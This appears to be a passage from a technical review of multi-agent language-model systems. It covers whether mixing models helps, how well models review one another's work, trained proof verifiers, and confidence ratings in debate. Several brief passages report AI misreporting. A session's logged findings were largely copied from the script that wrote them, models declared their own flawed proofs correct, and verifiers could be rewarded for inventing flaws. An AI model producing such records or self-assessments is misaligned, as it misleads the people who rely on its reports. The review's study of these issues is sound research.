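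*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favorable result for mixing agents. Across seven benchmarks, two agents with different models and assigned roles did as well as sixteen identical agents. But the score for identical agents is an average over three small models, so the weaker ones lower it. The result therefore shows that mixing beats picking one of the three models at random, but leaves open whether it beats sixteen agents that all use the best one.

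Marjanović and colleagues did compare mixed pools of models with each pool's best member, and the pools usually did worse. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the best model scored 29.4% with one answer and 32.2% with a vote among five of its own answers. Nearly all mixed pools scored lower than their best member did by voting alone, even though every model contributed five answers and the pool therefore had more answers to vote on. The occasional exceptions in voting were pools from a single model family. Yet larger pools more often contained a correct answer, so the loss came from the difficulty of picking it out.

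Repeated sampling is therefore the better choice when one model is clearly stronger and the team has no good way to recognize a correct draft. Mixing models is more likely to help when they are about equally accurate and fail on different questions, and Chen found that a diverse team beat repeated samples of one model under those conditions. Even then, repeated samples from one of the models can still do better. Li and colleagues paired two small models that scored 66.2% and 66.4% on a general-knowledge test. Combining three drafts from each gave 70.7%, while six drafts from one model gave 69.0% and six from the other gave 71.3%.

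Mixing models can also reduce the risk of choosing the wrong one when nobody knows in advance which suits the question. In Li and colleagues' test combining general knowledge, code and mathematics, the best mix scored 60.0%, against 59.7% for repeated drafts from the model with the best overall average. Using the right specialist for each subject, with the same aggregator, raised the score to 62.7%. However, none of these teams exchanged written reviews, and a model whose vote makes the team's answer worse could still be a useful critic if it catches errors that the best model misses.

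## Review: how well do models find one another's errors?

A useful reviewer catches wrong solutions and leaves right ones alone. A reviewer that simply becomes stricter can catch more wrong solutions but also reject more right ones, so measuring its skill takes more than one number.

### Scoring a reviewer

Suppose a reviewer reads 100 solutions, 40 of which are wrong. It rejects 45 solutions, of which 30 are wrong and 15 are correct.

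Reviewer recall is the share of wrong solutions (or of planted errors) that the reviewer flags, here 30 out of 40, or 75%. Reviewer precision is the share of its warnings that point to a real error, here 30 out of 45, or 67%. A false rejection is the rejection of a correct solution. This reviewer made 15 of them among 60 correct solutions, a rate of 25%. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* in one figure:

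$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R} = \frac{2 \times 0.67 \times 0.75}{0.67 + 0.75} \approx 0.71.$$

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A reviewer that rejected all 100 solutions would have a recall of 100% but a precision of 40%, for an F1 of 0.57. Kwon (2026) points out in *We Fixed the Scorer First* that a review tool can inflate its precision just by dropping doubtful findings, and that readers can't tell from the reported precision how many of those findings were real.

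A reviewer's precision also depends on how often the author is wrong. If the author improves until only 10 of its 100 solutions are wrong, and the reviewer still flags 75% of wrong solutions and 25% of correct ones, the reviewer will issue about 7.5 justified warnings and 22.5 unjustified ones. Its precision falls from 67% to 25%, although its skill hasn't changed. Reviewers of strong models therefore need a very low false-rejection rate, or most of their objections will be mistaken.

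*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure closer to what a team wants to know. Called verifier gain, it is the increase in accuracy when the author keeps writing new solutions until the reviewer accepts one. In the example, the reviewer accepts 55 solutions, of which 45 are correct, so an accepted solution is right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for an unreviewed one. The verifier gain is therefore 22 points, which is the most this procedure can add in the long run. However, this is a gain over a single answer, and the extra solutions could instead have been used in a majority vote.

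### Models are lenient with their own mistakes

Lu and colleagues had 37 open models solve problems from nine benchmarks and judge their own and one another's solutions as correct or incorrect. Self-review gave the smallest gains, review by another model from the same family gave slightly larger ones, and review by a model from a different family gave the largest. The more two models' solutions resembled each other, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers.

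Better problem-solvers were more accurate judges overall, but they were also more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or other models in their family. Among the newer reasoning models, self-review added almost nothing. Lu and colleagues suspect this is because these models already do most of their checking while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

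Reviews helped more with mathematics and logic puzzles than with factual questions. Checking a completed sudoku takes much less work than solving it, but a reviewer that lacks a fact can't check whether the author got it right.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models accepted their own wrong answers to medical questions about images more readily than other models' wrong answers. Six models judged the same collection of wrong answers, produced by all six, in a fresh conversation and without knowing who had written them. The analysis adjusted for how readily each judge accepted wrong answers in general and how convincing each author's errors were. For all six judges, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when it was their own. A judge that accepts half of the other models' errors would therefore accept 70% to 90% of its own.

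These results count against the usual design, in which every agent is a copy of one model. Reviewing in a separate conversation doesn't remove the problem, since the judges in *Verification Mirage* did that and weren't told the answers were their own.

### A fresh session or a different model

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared several kinds of reviewer on longer pieces of work. It used 30 Korean texts written by Claude Opus 4.6: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each text contained five planted errors, for a total of 150: a false statement, an internal contradiction, a neglected circumstance, a failure the work couldn't recover from, and a missing function. The study ran ten kinds of review three times each on every text, for a total of 900 sessions.

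In some reviews, Claude checked the text in the same session where it had written it. In others, the reviewer was Claude in a fresh session or one of three models from other companies. A program counted an error as found if a reviewer's comment matched its location or enough of its keywords. The table shows the average percentage of errors found for six of the ten kinds of error. The reviewers in the last four rows saw only the text, not the request that had produced it.

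| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same session | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| Same model, second pass in that session | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |
| Same model, fresh session | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2 | 23.9 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.2 | 29.3 | 29.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5 | 39.8 | 32.1 |

Every reviewer missed most of the errors. Only the second pass differed significantly from the fresh session, and it did worse. Measured precision was low partly because the program counted a warning as false if it pointed to a real defect that nobody had planted.

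The reviewers differed more in which errors they found. In the first run, Claude's fresh-session review matched 56 errors and the GPT-5.4 review matched 64. Together, this mixed pair matched 85, or 56.7% of the planted errors, and 35 of those 85 (41.2%) appeared in both reviews. Two fresh-session reviews by Claude, which also took two calls, matched 64, or 42.7%. The result depends on which runs are paired, since the three fresh-session runs matched 56, 37 and 29 errors. But the worst mixed pair, at 44.7%, covered more than the best pair of Claude reviews.

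The mixed pair may have done better simply because GPT-5.4 is a better reviewer than Claude. Its single review found as many errors as the two Claude reviews together. When Song compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews, on the 29 texts without a failed session, the mixed pair's lead shrank to 82 errors against 76, which is not statistically significant. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the benefit of a different reviewer from that of a stronger one. Using a different model also didn't always help, since the F1 of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest of the three outside models, was no better than that of same-session review.

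Another weakness is that the records of the 360 same-model sessions contain no raw model output, only findings that the software session running the experiment had copied into files. In one run, 92% of the descriptions appear word for word in the script that wrote the files. Song excluded that run and calls the other same-model records unverified. The matching program may also have treated the reviewers unequally. Its keywords were in Korean, but 20 of the 30 fresh-session reviews in the first run were in English, so it may have missed some correct findings.

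Planted errors may also hide the leniency that Lu and colleagues found. According to Song's logs, Claude inserted the errors deliberately, in separate sessions. Because Claude knew they were errors when it inserted them, a fresh copy of Claude has no particular reason to share them. An outside reviewer's advantage could be larger on errors that a model makes naturally.

Kwon's study shows how easily chance can produce a difference between reviewers. Kwon ran several review pipelines three times each on eight pieces of code with planted defects. A two-pass version found the defect in 22 of 24 runs, and a single-pass version in 14. If the runs were independent, chance would produce a gap this large less than 2% of the time (*p* = 0.017). But repeated reviews of the same code tend to succeed or fail together, and when Kwon treated the eight pieces as the units, *p* rose to 0.0625, above the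 usual threshold. Two versions with identical first-pass prompts found the defect on that pass in 15 and 20 of 24 runs. Song's tests compare averages for each of the 30 texts, so they don't count repeats as new evidence.

### A critic that checks the reviewer

If reviewers both miss errors and invent them, another agent could check their reviews. In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) built a programming system in which a main agent writes the code, a reviewer reviews it, and a critic examines the review. All three agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

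The procedure has two loops. In the inner loop, the code stays fixed so that the agents don't rewrite it while they still disagree about what is wrong with it. The reviewer writes a review, a fresh critic accepts or challenges it, and the reviewer responds, until they agree or have gone through five rounds. In the outer loop, the main agent edits the code using the agreed review, and the inner loop starts again on the new version. The process ends when the critic and reviewer agree on the first attempt that the code has no flaws.

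Qiu and Gill compared six methods on 105 LiveCodeBench problems, 57 of them labelled hard. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems marked automatically with hidden tests.

| Method | Agents | All problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1 | 77% | 35 of 57 |
| Self-review | 1 | 77% | 35 of 57 |
| One reviewer | 2 | 77% | 36 of 57 |
| Two independent reviewers | 3 | 75% | 34 of 57 |
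| MARS, with three reviewers and a meta-reviewer | 5 | 82% | 39 of 57 |
| Adversarial Review | 3 | 87% | 43 of 57 |

Methods with one or two ordinary reviewers solved no more problems than a single attempt. Adversarial Review solved about ten more than those methods, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. It solved only about five more than MARS, which could well be chance. The number of agents is a poor guide to how many model calls a method makes, since the reviewer and critic may exchange several messages about each version. None of the six methods generated several programs independently and selected one, so the comparison doesn't show whether using the calls for a critic was better than using them for more attempts.

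The same procedure did badly when Qiu and Gill tested only the reviews. They used SWE-PRBench, a set of 100 real pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) with the comments human reviewers made on them. GPT-5.2 judged which of the agents' comments matched the human ones. A single reviewer reached an F1 of 0.495 and two independent reviewers 0.503, but Adversarial Review, which adds a critic, reached only 0.457.

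Two cases suggest why. In one, the reviewer found a real bug and added two or three vague concerns. The critic agreed with all of them and added another speculative one. GPT-5.2 marked three of the five resulting comments as fabricated. In the other, the reviewer approved a change and the critic raised a concern that Qiu and Gill later confirmed by hand. The reviewer replied confidently without citing any code, the critic gave in, and the final review left out the bug. The protocol pushed the two agents to agree, which they could do without settling whether the bug was real.

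Qiu and Gill then changed only the prompts. The critic now had to agree, disagree and cite code that contradicted the review, or raise a concern it couldn't back with code. If the critic cited code, the reviewer had to revise its claim. If the critic only raised a concern, the reviewer had to cite code, either to confirm the bug or to drop it. A confident reply was no longer enough to end the argument, and F1 rose to 0.533, the highest of the methods tested.

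That rise is encouraging, but some of it may not carry over to other pull requests, because Qiu and Gill wrote the new prompts after studying failures on this benchmark and appear to have tested them on the same 100 pull requests. The human comments are also an imperfect answer key, because a valid criticism that no human made counts as an error.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported issues from real software projects, Adversarial Review fixed 75.2%, compared with 71.6% for a single agent and 72.6% for MARS. It used about 4.5 times as many tokens as the single agent. In one issue it fixed, clearing a chart in a plotting library also deleted the settings that hid certain labels. The single agent and MARS wrote patches that restored the settings after they were deleted. Adversarial Review's reviewer made the same mistake at first, but the critic noticed, and the final patch stopped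 the library from deleting the settings. Of the three patches, only this one passed the tests.

In one failure, the task was to add one new option to a program that writes tables. The reviewer raised the case where a user calls the reading function separately, and the critic didn't object that this was irrelevant. The main agent added code for that case and its patch failed, while the single agent's smaller patch passed. A reviewer can do harm without saying anything false if it leads the author to solve a different problem.

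### Training a reviewer

The reviewers discussed so far were all general-purpose models following a prompt. Developers can also train a model to review by rewarding it for good reviews, but it is hard to decide what to reward.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a reviewer for mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. Checking a proof against an answer key can't show whether it is sound, so the reviewer has to judge the argument itself. This reviewer, which they call a verifier, lists the problems it sees and scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor gaps, or 0 if it is fundamentally flawed.

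The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. They then trained the verifier by reinforcement learning, a method in which a model tries many responses and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. If *s* is the mathematicians' score and *s*′ the verifier's, the reward was

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times (1 - |s' - s|),$$

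where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the review has the required layout and 0 otherwise.

This reward depends only on the score, not the criticism. If a proof deserves 0 because its third step is false, a verifier that gives it 0 but criticizes an imaginary flaw in the first step still earns the full reward. Training could therefore produce a reviewer that scores bad proofs correctly but invents their flaws. An author couldn't use those criticisms to repair a proof.

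To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to review the reviews. Mathematicians graded a set of reviews on whether the alleged problems existed and justified the score, and the meta-verifier learned to reproduce those grades. Its grade then became another factor in the verifier's reward:

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}.$$

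Here $R_{\text{score}}$ is the term in brackets from the first formula. Because the factors multiply, a correct score supported by an invented flaw now earns little or nothing.

On proofs set aside for testing, the average quality of the reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. So the verifier's complaints became more truthful, but it got no better at telling good proofs from bad ones. The quality figures also come from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to win its approval. Grades from mathematicians would be stronger evidence of whether the reviews improved.

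Shao and colleagues then used the verifier to train an author. Before this training, the author tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. The reward gave a weight of 0.76 to the quality of the proof and 0.24 to the accuracy of the author's own review of it. The reward is therefore always higher for admitting an error than for hiding it, and higher still for fixing it. A correct proof with an accurate self-review scores 1. A worthless proof scores 0.24 if the author describes its flaws accurately, and 0 if the author claims that it is correct.

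For each of the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and reviewed each one 64 times. It then rewrote the most promising proofs to address the criticisms, stopping after 16 rounds or once a proof passed all 64 reviews. Mathematicians who checked the results found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human scored 90. These results don't separate the benefit of review from the benefit of using more computation, since the first round alone took 4,096 reviews.

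Repeating a review many times raises both the chance of catching a flaw and the chance of rejecting a correct proof. If each review has a 5% chance of spotting a certain flaw, independently of the others, 64 reviews will miss it only 4% of the time. But if each has a 1% chance of objecting to a correct proof, that proof will pass all 64 only 53% of the time. The procedure therefore needs reviewers that almost never invent problems, which was the purpose of the meta-verifier. Repeating reviews with the same model doesn't help if the model cannot detect the flaw at all.

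Shao and colleagues also had the system label its own training data. The verifier reviewed each new proof several times, the meta-verifier checked every complaint, and a proof received a low score only if enough complaints were confirmed. In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced human labelling entirely, and in checks they agreed well with the mathematicians' judgments.

### Reviews in teams that share one reward

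Agents seldom check one another's work unless their instructions tell them to. In *What Do Agents Communicate?*, Chun and Ahmed (2026) sorted the contents of 41,330 conversations among three agents. When one agent had the role of opposing another, between 30% and 44% of messages contained some verification. In set-ups closer to the debate method of Du and colleagues, the share was always below 10% and usually below 1%. Removing the verification or the reasoning from the messages lowered performance.

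Training can change how often agents check. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of a chief executive and up to eight specialists, all copies of one model. The chief executive hires the specialists, gives them job titles and can dismiss them. The agents work in shared files and send messages. The team receives a single reward for its result, so an agent gets no separate credit for writing a valuable review.

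Reviews nevertheless became more common. Zarov and colleagues counted a message as a review if it evaluated a teammate's work and gave a verdict. The share of teams with at least one review rose from 40% to 67% during training, and the share of specialists hired under titles such as verifier, critic or auditor rose from 13% to 26%. Part of the first increase may have occurred because teams were working for longer by the end and had more time to write a review. But longer sessions don't explain why the tokens spent writing and reading reviews rose from 900 to 2,900 per hour of work.

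The best reviews contained something a teammate could check. One team was trying to prove a lemma that, however the numbers 1 to 5 are colored with two colors, some three different numbers of the same color satisfy *x* + *y* = *z*. A critic replied that the lemma was false and gave a counterexample with 1, 2 and 4 in red and 3 and 5 in blue. A teammate could confirm this by trying the possible sums. The team submitted another agent's proof and got full marks.

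In other cases the reviewer recalculated a result. A verifier on an optical design task reran 30 test cases and found that a teammate's design failed every optical requirement. The design scored 0.00148, but the teammate had reported 0.167681. The teammate recomputed the score and found a bug in its script. In another case, an analyst tested a fight-betting model on past results not used to build it, and the model lost 4.4% of the money staked. The earlier profits had appeared only on data used to build the model, and the chief executive told the team to stop betting.

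Reviewers in these teams also made mistakes. One told a colleague that the chemical notation C3CCC3 stood for a ring of three carbon atoms. The colleague counted four Cs and rejected the correction.

The rise in reviewing suggests that reviewing helped the teams earn their reward, but doesn't prove it, because training can also reinforce a habit that merely accompanies success. Zarov and colleagues report no recall or precision for the reviews. In their tests on 12 benchmarks, eight independent attempts followed by a selection scored about as well on average as teams with eight specialists, though the teams needed just over half the time.

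### Reading the work or running it

A reviewer can learn something that none of the agents knew by running the program or repeating the calculation. If it only reads the work, it must predict what the program will do or trust that the calculation is right.

Reviewers make little use of this option by default. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested code-review agents on changes with known bugs and found that running code made up only 8% of their activity, while reading and searching made up 75%. The agents opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs and made some complaint about that file in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%, so most misses happened after the agent had opened the right file. Claude Opus 5, the best model tested, identified the bug 75% of the time.

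In one example from Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, a condition in the code was wrong, but a comment beside it and the description of the change both stated what it was supposed to do. Every model approved the change. A reviewer that reads an author's explanation can mistake what the code is meant to do for what it does, whereas a test that runs the code doesn't rely on the explanation.

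OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that its trained code reviewer improved in both recall and precision when it could search the whole project and run code. The reviewer is part of the same model that writes the code, so these tools may make up for some of the weakness of self-review. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that the reviewer examines every pull request at the company and that more than 80% of developers' reactions to it are positive. Those reactions are evidence about precision but provide little evidence about recall, because developers can't react to a warning the reviewer never gave.

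More evidence helps reviewers only if it is reliable. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied when a weaker model can judge whether a stronger model's patch solves a problem. On 154 attempts by GPT-5.4, reviewers given unchecked structured evidence caught more faulty patches but also rejected more good ones, so they became stricter without clearly getting better at telling the two apart. The researchers also gave weak reviewers the official test results as decisive evidence, and concluded that these reviewers have real potential when such evidence is available. Larger reviewers were not consistently better than smaller ones.

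Official tests usually don't exist when an agent is doing new work, but agents can write their own. Guo and colleagues used generated tests only if they failed on the original code, since a test that passes before the fix can't show that the fix worked. The main obstacle is still making such tests as reliable as the official ones. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a similar shortage in training, where programs with their own test cases are scarce even in curated sets of competition problems. This shortage is a reason to train reviewers that predict whether code works without running it.

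Even cheap models can often fix an error once they are given a reliable finding. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), coding agents had to repair code that broke a project's rules, and a repair counted only if the software still built. When the agents received findings from an outside source, the success rate rose from 26% to 69% for Claude Haiku, from 46% to 90% for Sonnet and from 45% to 93% for Fable 5.1. Haiku with the findings did better than Fable without them, which suggests that the agents' main difficulty was noticing the violations.

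Accurate criticism can help a model less than another attempt would. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026) examines formal proofs, which are written in a language that a computer can check, so the reviewer is a program that makes no mistakes about whether a proof is valid. A Qwen model solved 40 of 167 problems when it received its failed proof and the checker's correct diagnosis, and 45 when it tried again without them. DeepSeek-Prover, a model specialized in such proofs, solved 12 of 137 with them and 34 without. In longer sequences of repairs, Qwen also had to read about 9,100 tokens per attempt, compared with 115 for a fresh start, and repair showed no advantage when both methods were given the same total number of tokens.

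The checker was still needed in both conditions to identify the successful proofs, but passing its diagnosis back to the author did not help. A team with a dependable test may therefore gain more by using it to select among independent drafts than by turning its results into criticism.

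## Confidence ratings: do they tell good reviews from bad?

An author agent that receives one justified warning and one invented warning has to decide which to act on. To help it decide, many protocols have each reviewer attach a confidence rating. If agents also rate their own answers, the ratings can be used to give more confident agents more weight in the final vote. Xu and colleagues use ratings only to guide revision. A rating takes only a few tokens, so even a small gain in accuracy would justify including it.

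### Calibration and ranking

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of being right. If a reviewer is well calibrated, about 80% of the reviews it rates 8 out of 10 are right. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, describe the usual measure of the mismatch, expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the ratings into bins, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share that were right, and averages the gaps:

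$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|.$$

Here bin *b* contains $n_b$ of the *N* reviews, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of them that are right, and $\text{conf}_b$ is their average rating as a fraction. Suppose a reviewer rates five reviews 9 out of 10, of which three are right, and five others 6 out of 10, of which two are right. The gaps between rating and accuracy are 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the ECE is 0.25.

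An author choosing between two reviews cares more about whether the right one has the higher rating. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen right review has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The example has 5 right reviews and 5 wrong ones, which make 25 pairs of one right and one wrong review. The right review has the higher rating in 9 pairs, the ratings tie in 12, and the wrong review has the higher rating in 4. The AUROC is therefore (9 + 12/2) / 25 = 0.60.

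Replacing every 9 with 0.6 and every 6 with 0.4 would reduce the ECE to zero, but the AUROC would stay at 0.60 because the order wouldn't change.

Ratings can also be badly calibrated and still rank reviews well. In the egg problem, agent A rated its two correct reviews 10, while the two agents that wrongly approved A's solution rated theirs 9 and 7. With a separate bin for each rating, the ECE of these four reviews is 0.40, which is poor, but the ranking is perfect. The ranking was wrong in the book problem, where the mistaken approval of the $900 answer had a higher rating than the correct objection to it. Ratings can also be well calibrated but useless for ranking. A reviewer that is right half the time and always gives a 5 is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings can't show which of its reviews to believe.

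Confidence ratings that nearly all fall between 8 and 10 do little to help revision or voting. Reviewers that disagree will often give the same rating or ratings one point apart. In a vote weighted by raw ratings, two agents that agree have a combined weight of at least 16, and a lone dissenter has at most 10. In a team of three, the weights can therefore change the result only if all three answers differ. By the same arithmetic, they can't overturn even a one-vote lead in any team of up to eight.

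### Removing the ratings from the original protocol

Xu and colleagues tested whether confidence ratings help by deleting the sentence that asks for one from the review prompt. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with and without ratings. The last column converts the difference into a number of questions, using the study's limit of 500 questions per dataset.

| Dataset | With ratings | Without ratings | Difference in questions |
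|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.20 | 82.60 | +3 |
| SVAMP | 83.60 | 82.60 | +5 |
| AQuA | 65.35 | 63.78 | +4 |
| MultiArith | 98.00 | 97.60 | +2 |
| AddSub | 89.87 | 88.61 | +5 |
| SingleEq | 94.20 | 93.40 | +4 |
| ARC-c (science questions) | 88.40 | 88.60 | −1 |
| StrategyQA | 69.80 | 69.40 | +2 |
| Colored Objects | 73.20 | 74.40 | −3 |
| Penguins (questions about a table) | 79.45 | 79.45 | 0 |

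Ratings increased the number of correct answers on all six mathematics datasets, but only by a total of 23 out of about 2,650 questions. On the other four datasets, they reduced it by a net 2 out of about 1,400. On GSM8K, telling the agents they were good at mathematics had changed the score more than twice as much as the ratings did.

If ratings made no difference, they would come out ahead on all six mathematics datasets about once in 64 tries. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because mathematics was singled out after the results were known. Across all ten datasets, ratings won on seven, lost on two and tied on one, and chance would produce a record at least that good about 9% of the time. A small benefit in mathematics is plausible, but one run per dataset isn't enough to establish it.

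Xu and colleagues also checked 600 reviews from GSM8K and 600 from Penguins by hand, to see whether the confident ones were more often right. Most ratings were between 8 and 10, but at each of those levels far fewer than 80% of the reviews were right. The overconfidence was worse on Penguins, and the researchers suggest that this is why ratings didn't help outside mathematics. They may be right, but they checked only one dataset of each kind, and the difference they are explaining is only a few questions.

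### Confidence from token probabilities

Instead of trusting the number a reviewer writes, software can compute one from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MARS*, do this in a system where a meta-reviewer weighs several reviews of one author's solution. If a review consists of *N* tokens $t_1, \dots, t_N$, its confidence is

$$\text{Conf} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log P(t_k)\right),$$

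where $P(t_k)$ is the probability the model gave to token *k* after reading everything before it. This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. It always lies between 0 and 1, and a long review doesn't score lower merely for being long.

The formula measures how predictable a review's wording is, so a review can score high even if the model gave its verdict a low probability. Suppose a review has 100 tokens, and the model gave 99 of them a probability of 0.99. The other token decides between "correct" and "incorrect", and the model gave the word it drew a probability of only 0.05. The review still scores 0.96, because one token hardly affects the average. A false premise can also make the rest of a review more predictable. Once the reviewer has written that the two baskets hold 10 eggs between them, the equation *x* + 2*x* = 10 is a very likely continuation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge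 that estimating a model's uncertainty is still an unsolved problem. Their main comparisons test MARS as a whole, so they don't show how much the formula contributes.

*The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026), a study of essay scoring, suggests that token probabilities work less well for critics than for authors. One GPT-4o-mini agent argued for a range of scores and another challenged the argument. GPT-5-mini then judged whether each text contained a critical failure, such as invented evidence. Token probabilities identified these failures with an AUROC of 0.804 for the first agent but only 0.634 for the critic. This difference matters because a peer-review protocol needs confidence scores mostly for its critics. Both figures are probably a little too high, since the researchers tried many ways of summarizing the probabilities and reported the best. Another limitation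 is that the reference judgments came from a model.

### Rescaling ratings and calibrating them on known answers

*ReConcile* (2023), an early system in which different models discussed a question and then voted, converted confidence ratings that bunched near the top into more widely spaced weights. If a rating of 10 became a weight of 1.0 and an 8 became 0.3, for example, one agent with a 10 would outweigh two with 8s, which is impossible with raw ratings. On StrategyQA, the weighted vote beat both a plain majority vote and choosing the most confident agent's answer. But the researchers chose the weights after comparing several settings, which may have inflated the result. A fixed rule also gives a 9 the same weight from every model, even if one model is right 95% of the time when it gives a 9 and another only 60%.

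Labelled data, meaning questions with known answers, can correct for such differences. Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, used a standard method called Platt scaling. It converts a raw score *s* into a probability of being right,

$$P(\text{right} \mid s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(As + B)}},$$

and chooses *A* and *B* to fit how often answers with each score were right on a separate set of questions. They paired GPT-4o-mini with either Llama 3.1 70B or Phi-4, a smaller Microsoft model, and let each pair debate for two rounds after its first answers. Each agent saw the other's confidence, and the more confident agent's final answer became the team's.

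When the agents stated their own confidence ratings and Platt scaling adjusted them, the pairs scored 2.9 to 4.8 points higher across four benchmarks than in debates without ratings. Part of this gain comes from how the final answer was chosen, since pairs without ratings settled remaining disagreements at random. But the individual agents also finished with better answers. For example, Llama's final accuracy on a set of hard reasoning tasks rose from 69.3% to 75.0%.

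Other comparisons are less favorable. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, Llama scored 82.0% alone, while its team with GPT-4o-mini scored 78.3% without ratings and 83.1% with them. Most of the gain from ratings therefore only made up for the drop from debate. On a set of long arithmetic problems, Phi-4 alone scored 76.0%, more than any team it was part of. The study did not compare debate with a majority vote among six independent answers, which would have matched the number of responses in the debate.

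Debate with raw stated ratings scored an average of about 2.4 points higher than debate without ratings, and calibrating the ratings with Platt scaling raised that gain only to 3.6 points. With two agents, the rating just needs to be higher for the agent that is right, so ratings can be inflated as long as both models inflate them equally.

Calibrating each agent separately doesn't settle how sure a team should be when its agents agree. If two agents give the same answer with confidence $c_1$ and $c_2$, and their evidence is independent, the combined confidence is

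$$\frac{c_1 c_2}{c_1 c_2 + (1 - c_1)(1 - c_2)}.$$

If two agents each give an answer 0.8 confidence and their errors are independent, the combined confidence is 0.64 / 0.68, or about 0.94. But if the agents are copies that always make the same mistakes, it should stay at 0.8. Elahi and colleagues therefore reduce the combined evidence by a factor fitted on labelled data. Across 30 pairings of models and benchmarks, this correction improved calibration without changing how the system ranked answers by reliability.

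### When agents see one another's confidence

Sharing confidence ratings can move a team toward the right answer or away from it. Suppose 40% of the agents are right, and each agent revises by choosing an answer in proportion to its support among the others. Without ratings, the right answer keeps about 40% of the support on average. If support is weighted by confidence, and right answers are rated 8 and wrong ones 6, the right answer has 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 of the total weight of 6.8, or 47%. If the ratings are reversed, its share falls to 33%.

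Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, prove a general version of the favorable case. Their theorem assumes that more confident answers are more often right, so it can't show that agents meet this condition. They tried to make it true by training two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with reinforcement learning. The calibration part of the reward is proportional to

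$$z \log w + (1 - z)\log(1 - w),$$

where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *w* is the stated confidence as a fraction. Overclaiming is costly under this rule. An agent that is right 60% of the time earns −0.67 on average if it states 0.6, and −0.98 if it states 0.9. A second part of the reward is for giving the right answer after reading the other agents' answers and ratings.

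With five agents and five rounds, the trained debaters scored between 0.1 points lower and 6.2 points higher than a majority vote on six benchmarks. But the debate generated 25 responses per question while the vote used five, and training alone could have improved the answers. Zhu and colleagues also trained models to combine answers without any reward for calibration, which allows a better comparison. When both versions started from deliberately varied first answers, the version with the calibration reward scored between 0.1 points lower and 5.2 points higher. It scored slightly higher even on two benchmarks that were not part of the training. Trained confidence therefore seems to help small models, though usually by only a point or two.

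There is weaker evidence that displaying untrained ratings helps. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) gave teams of agents logic puzzles in which some characters always lie, some always tell the truth and one may do either. They compared debates with visible and hidden ratings, keeping everything else the same. Visible ratings raised the share of characters identified correctly by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.7, which is compatible with a modest benefit or none.

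In one of Lin and Hooi's experiments, the more confident agent was usually wrong after a round of debate. GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 answered MMLU questions, with uncalibrated token probabilities as their confidence scores. When they disagreed, one was right and their scores differed, the right agent was the more confident one in 129 of 212 cases (61%) before the debate but in only 27 of 99 (27%) after one round. Many disagreements had disappeared by then, and those that remained were probably the ones where a wrong agent was especially confident. The final answer was the more confident agent's, so choosing the less confident agent's would have got more of these 99 questions right. Overall accuracy was 80.1%, slightly below the 80.5% of debate without confidence ratings. When the scores were calibrated with Platt scaling, the right agent was still the more confident one in 57% of such cases after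 a round, and overall accuracy was 83.5%.

Debate can raise confidence whether or not it improves the answer. *CRAwDAD* (2025) describes debates between two reasoning models on questions about cause and effect. A model persuaded by its opponent usually became much more confident, and one that defended its answer did not become less confident. A high rating after a debate may therefore show only that the agents agree. Still, debate could correct confident mistakes. In 577 cases, it led to the right answer after the first speaker had given a wrong one with more than 90% confidence.

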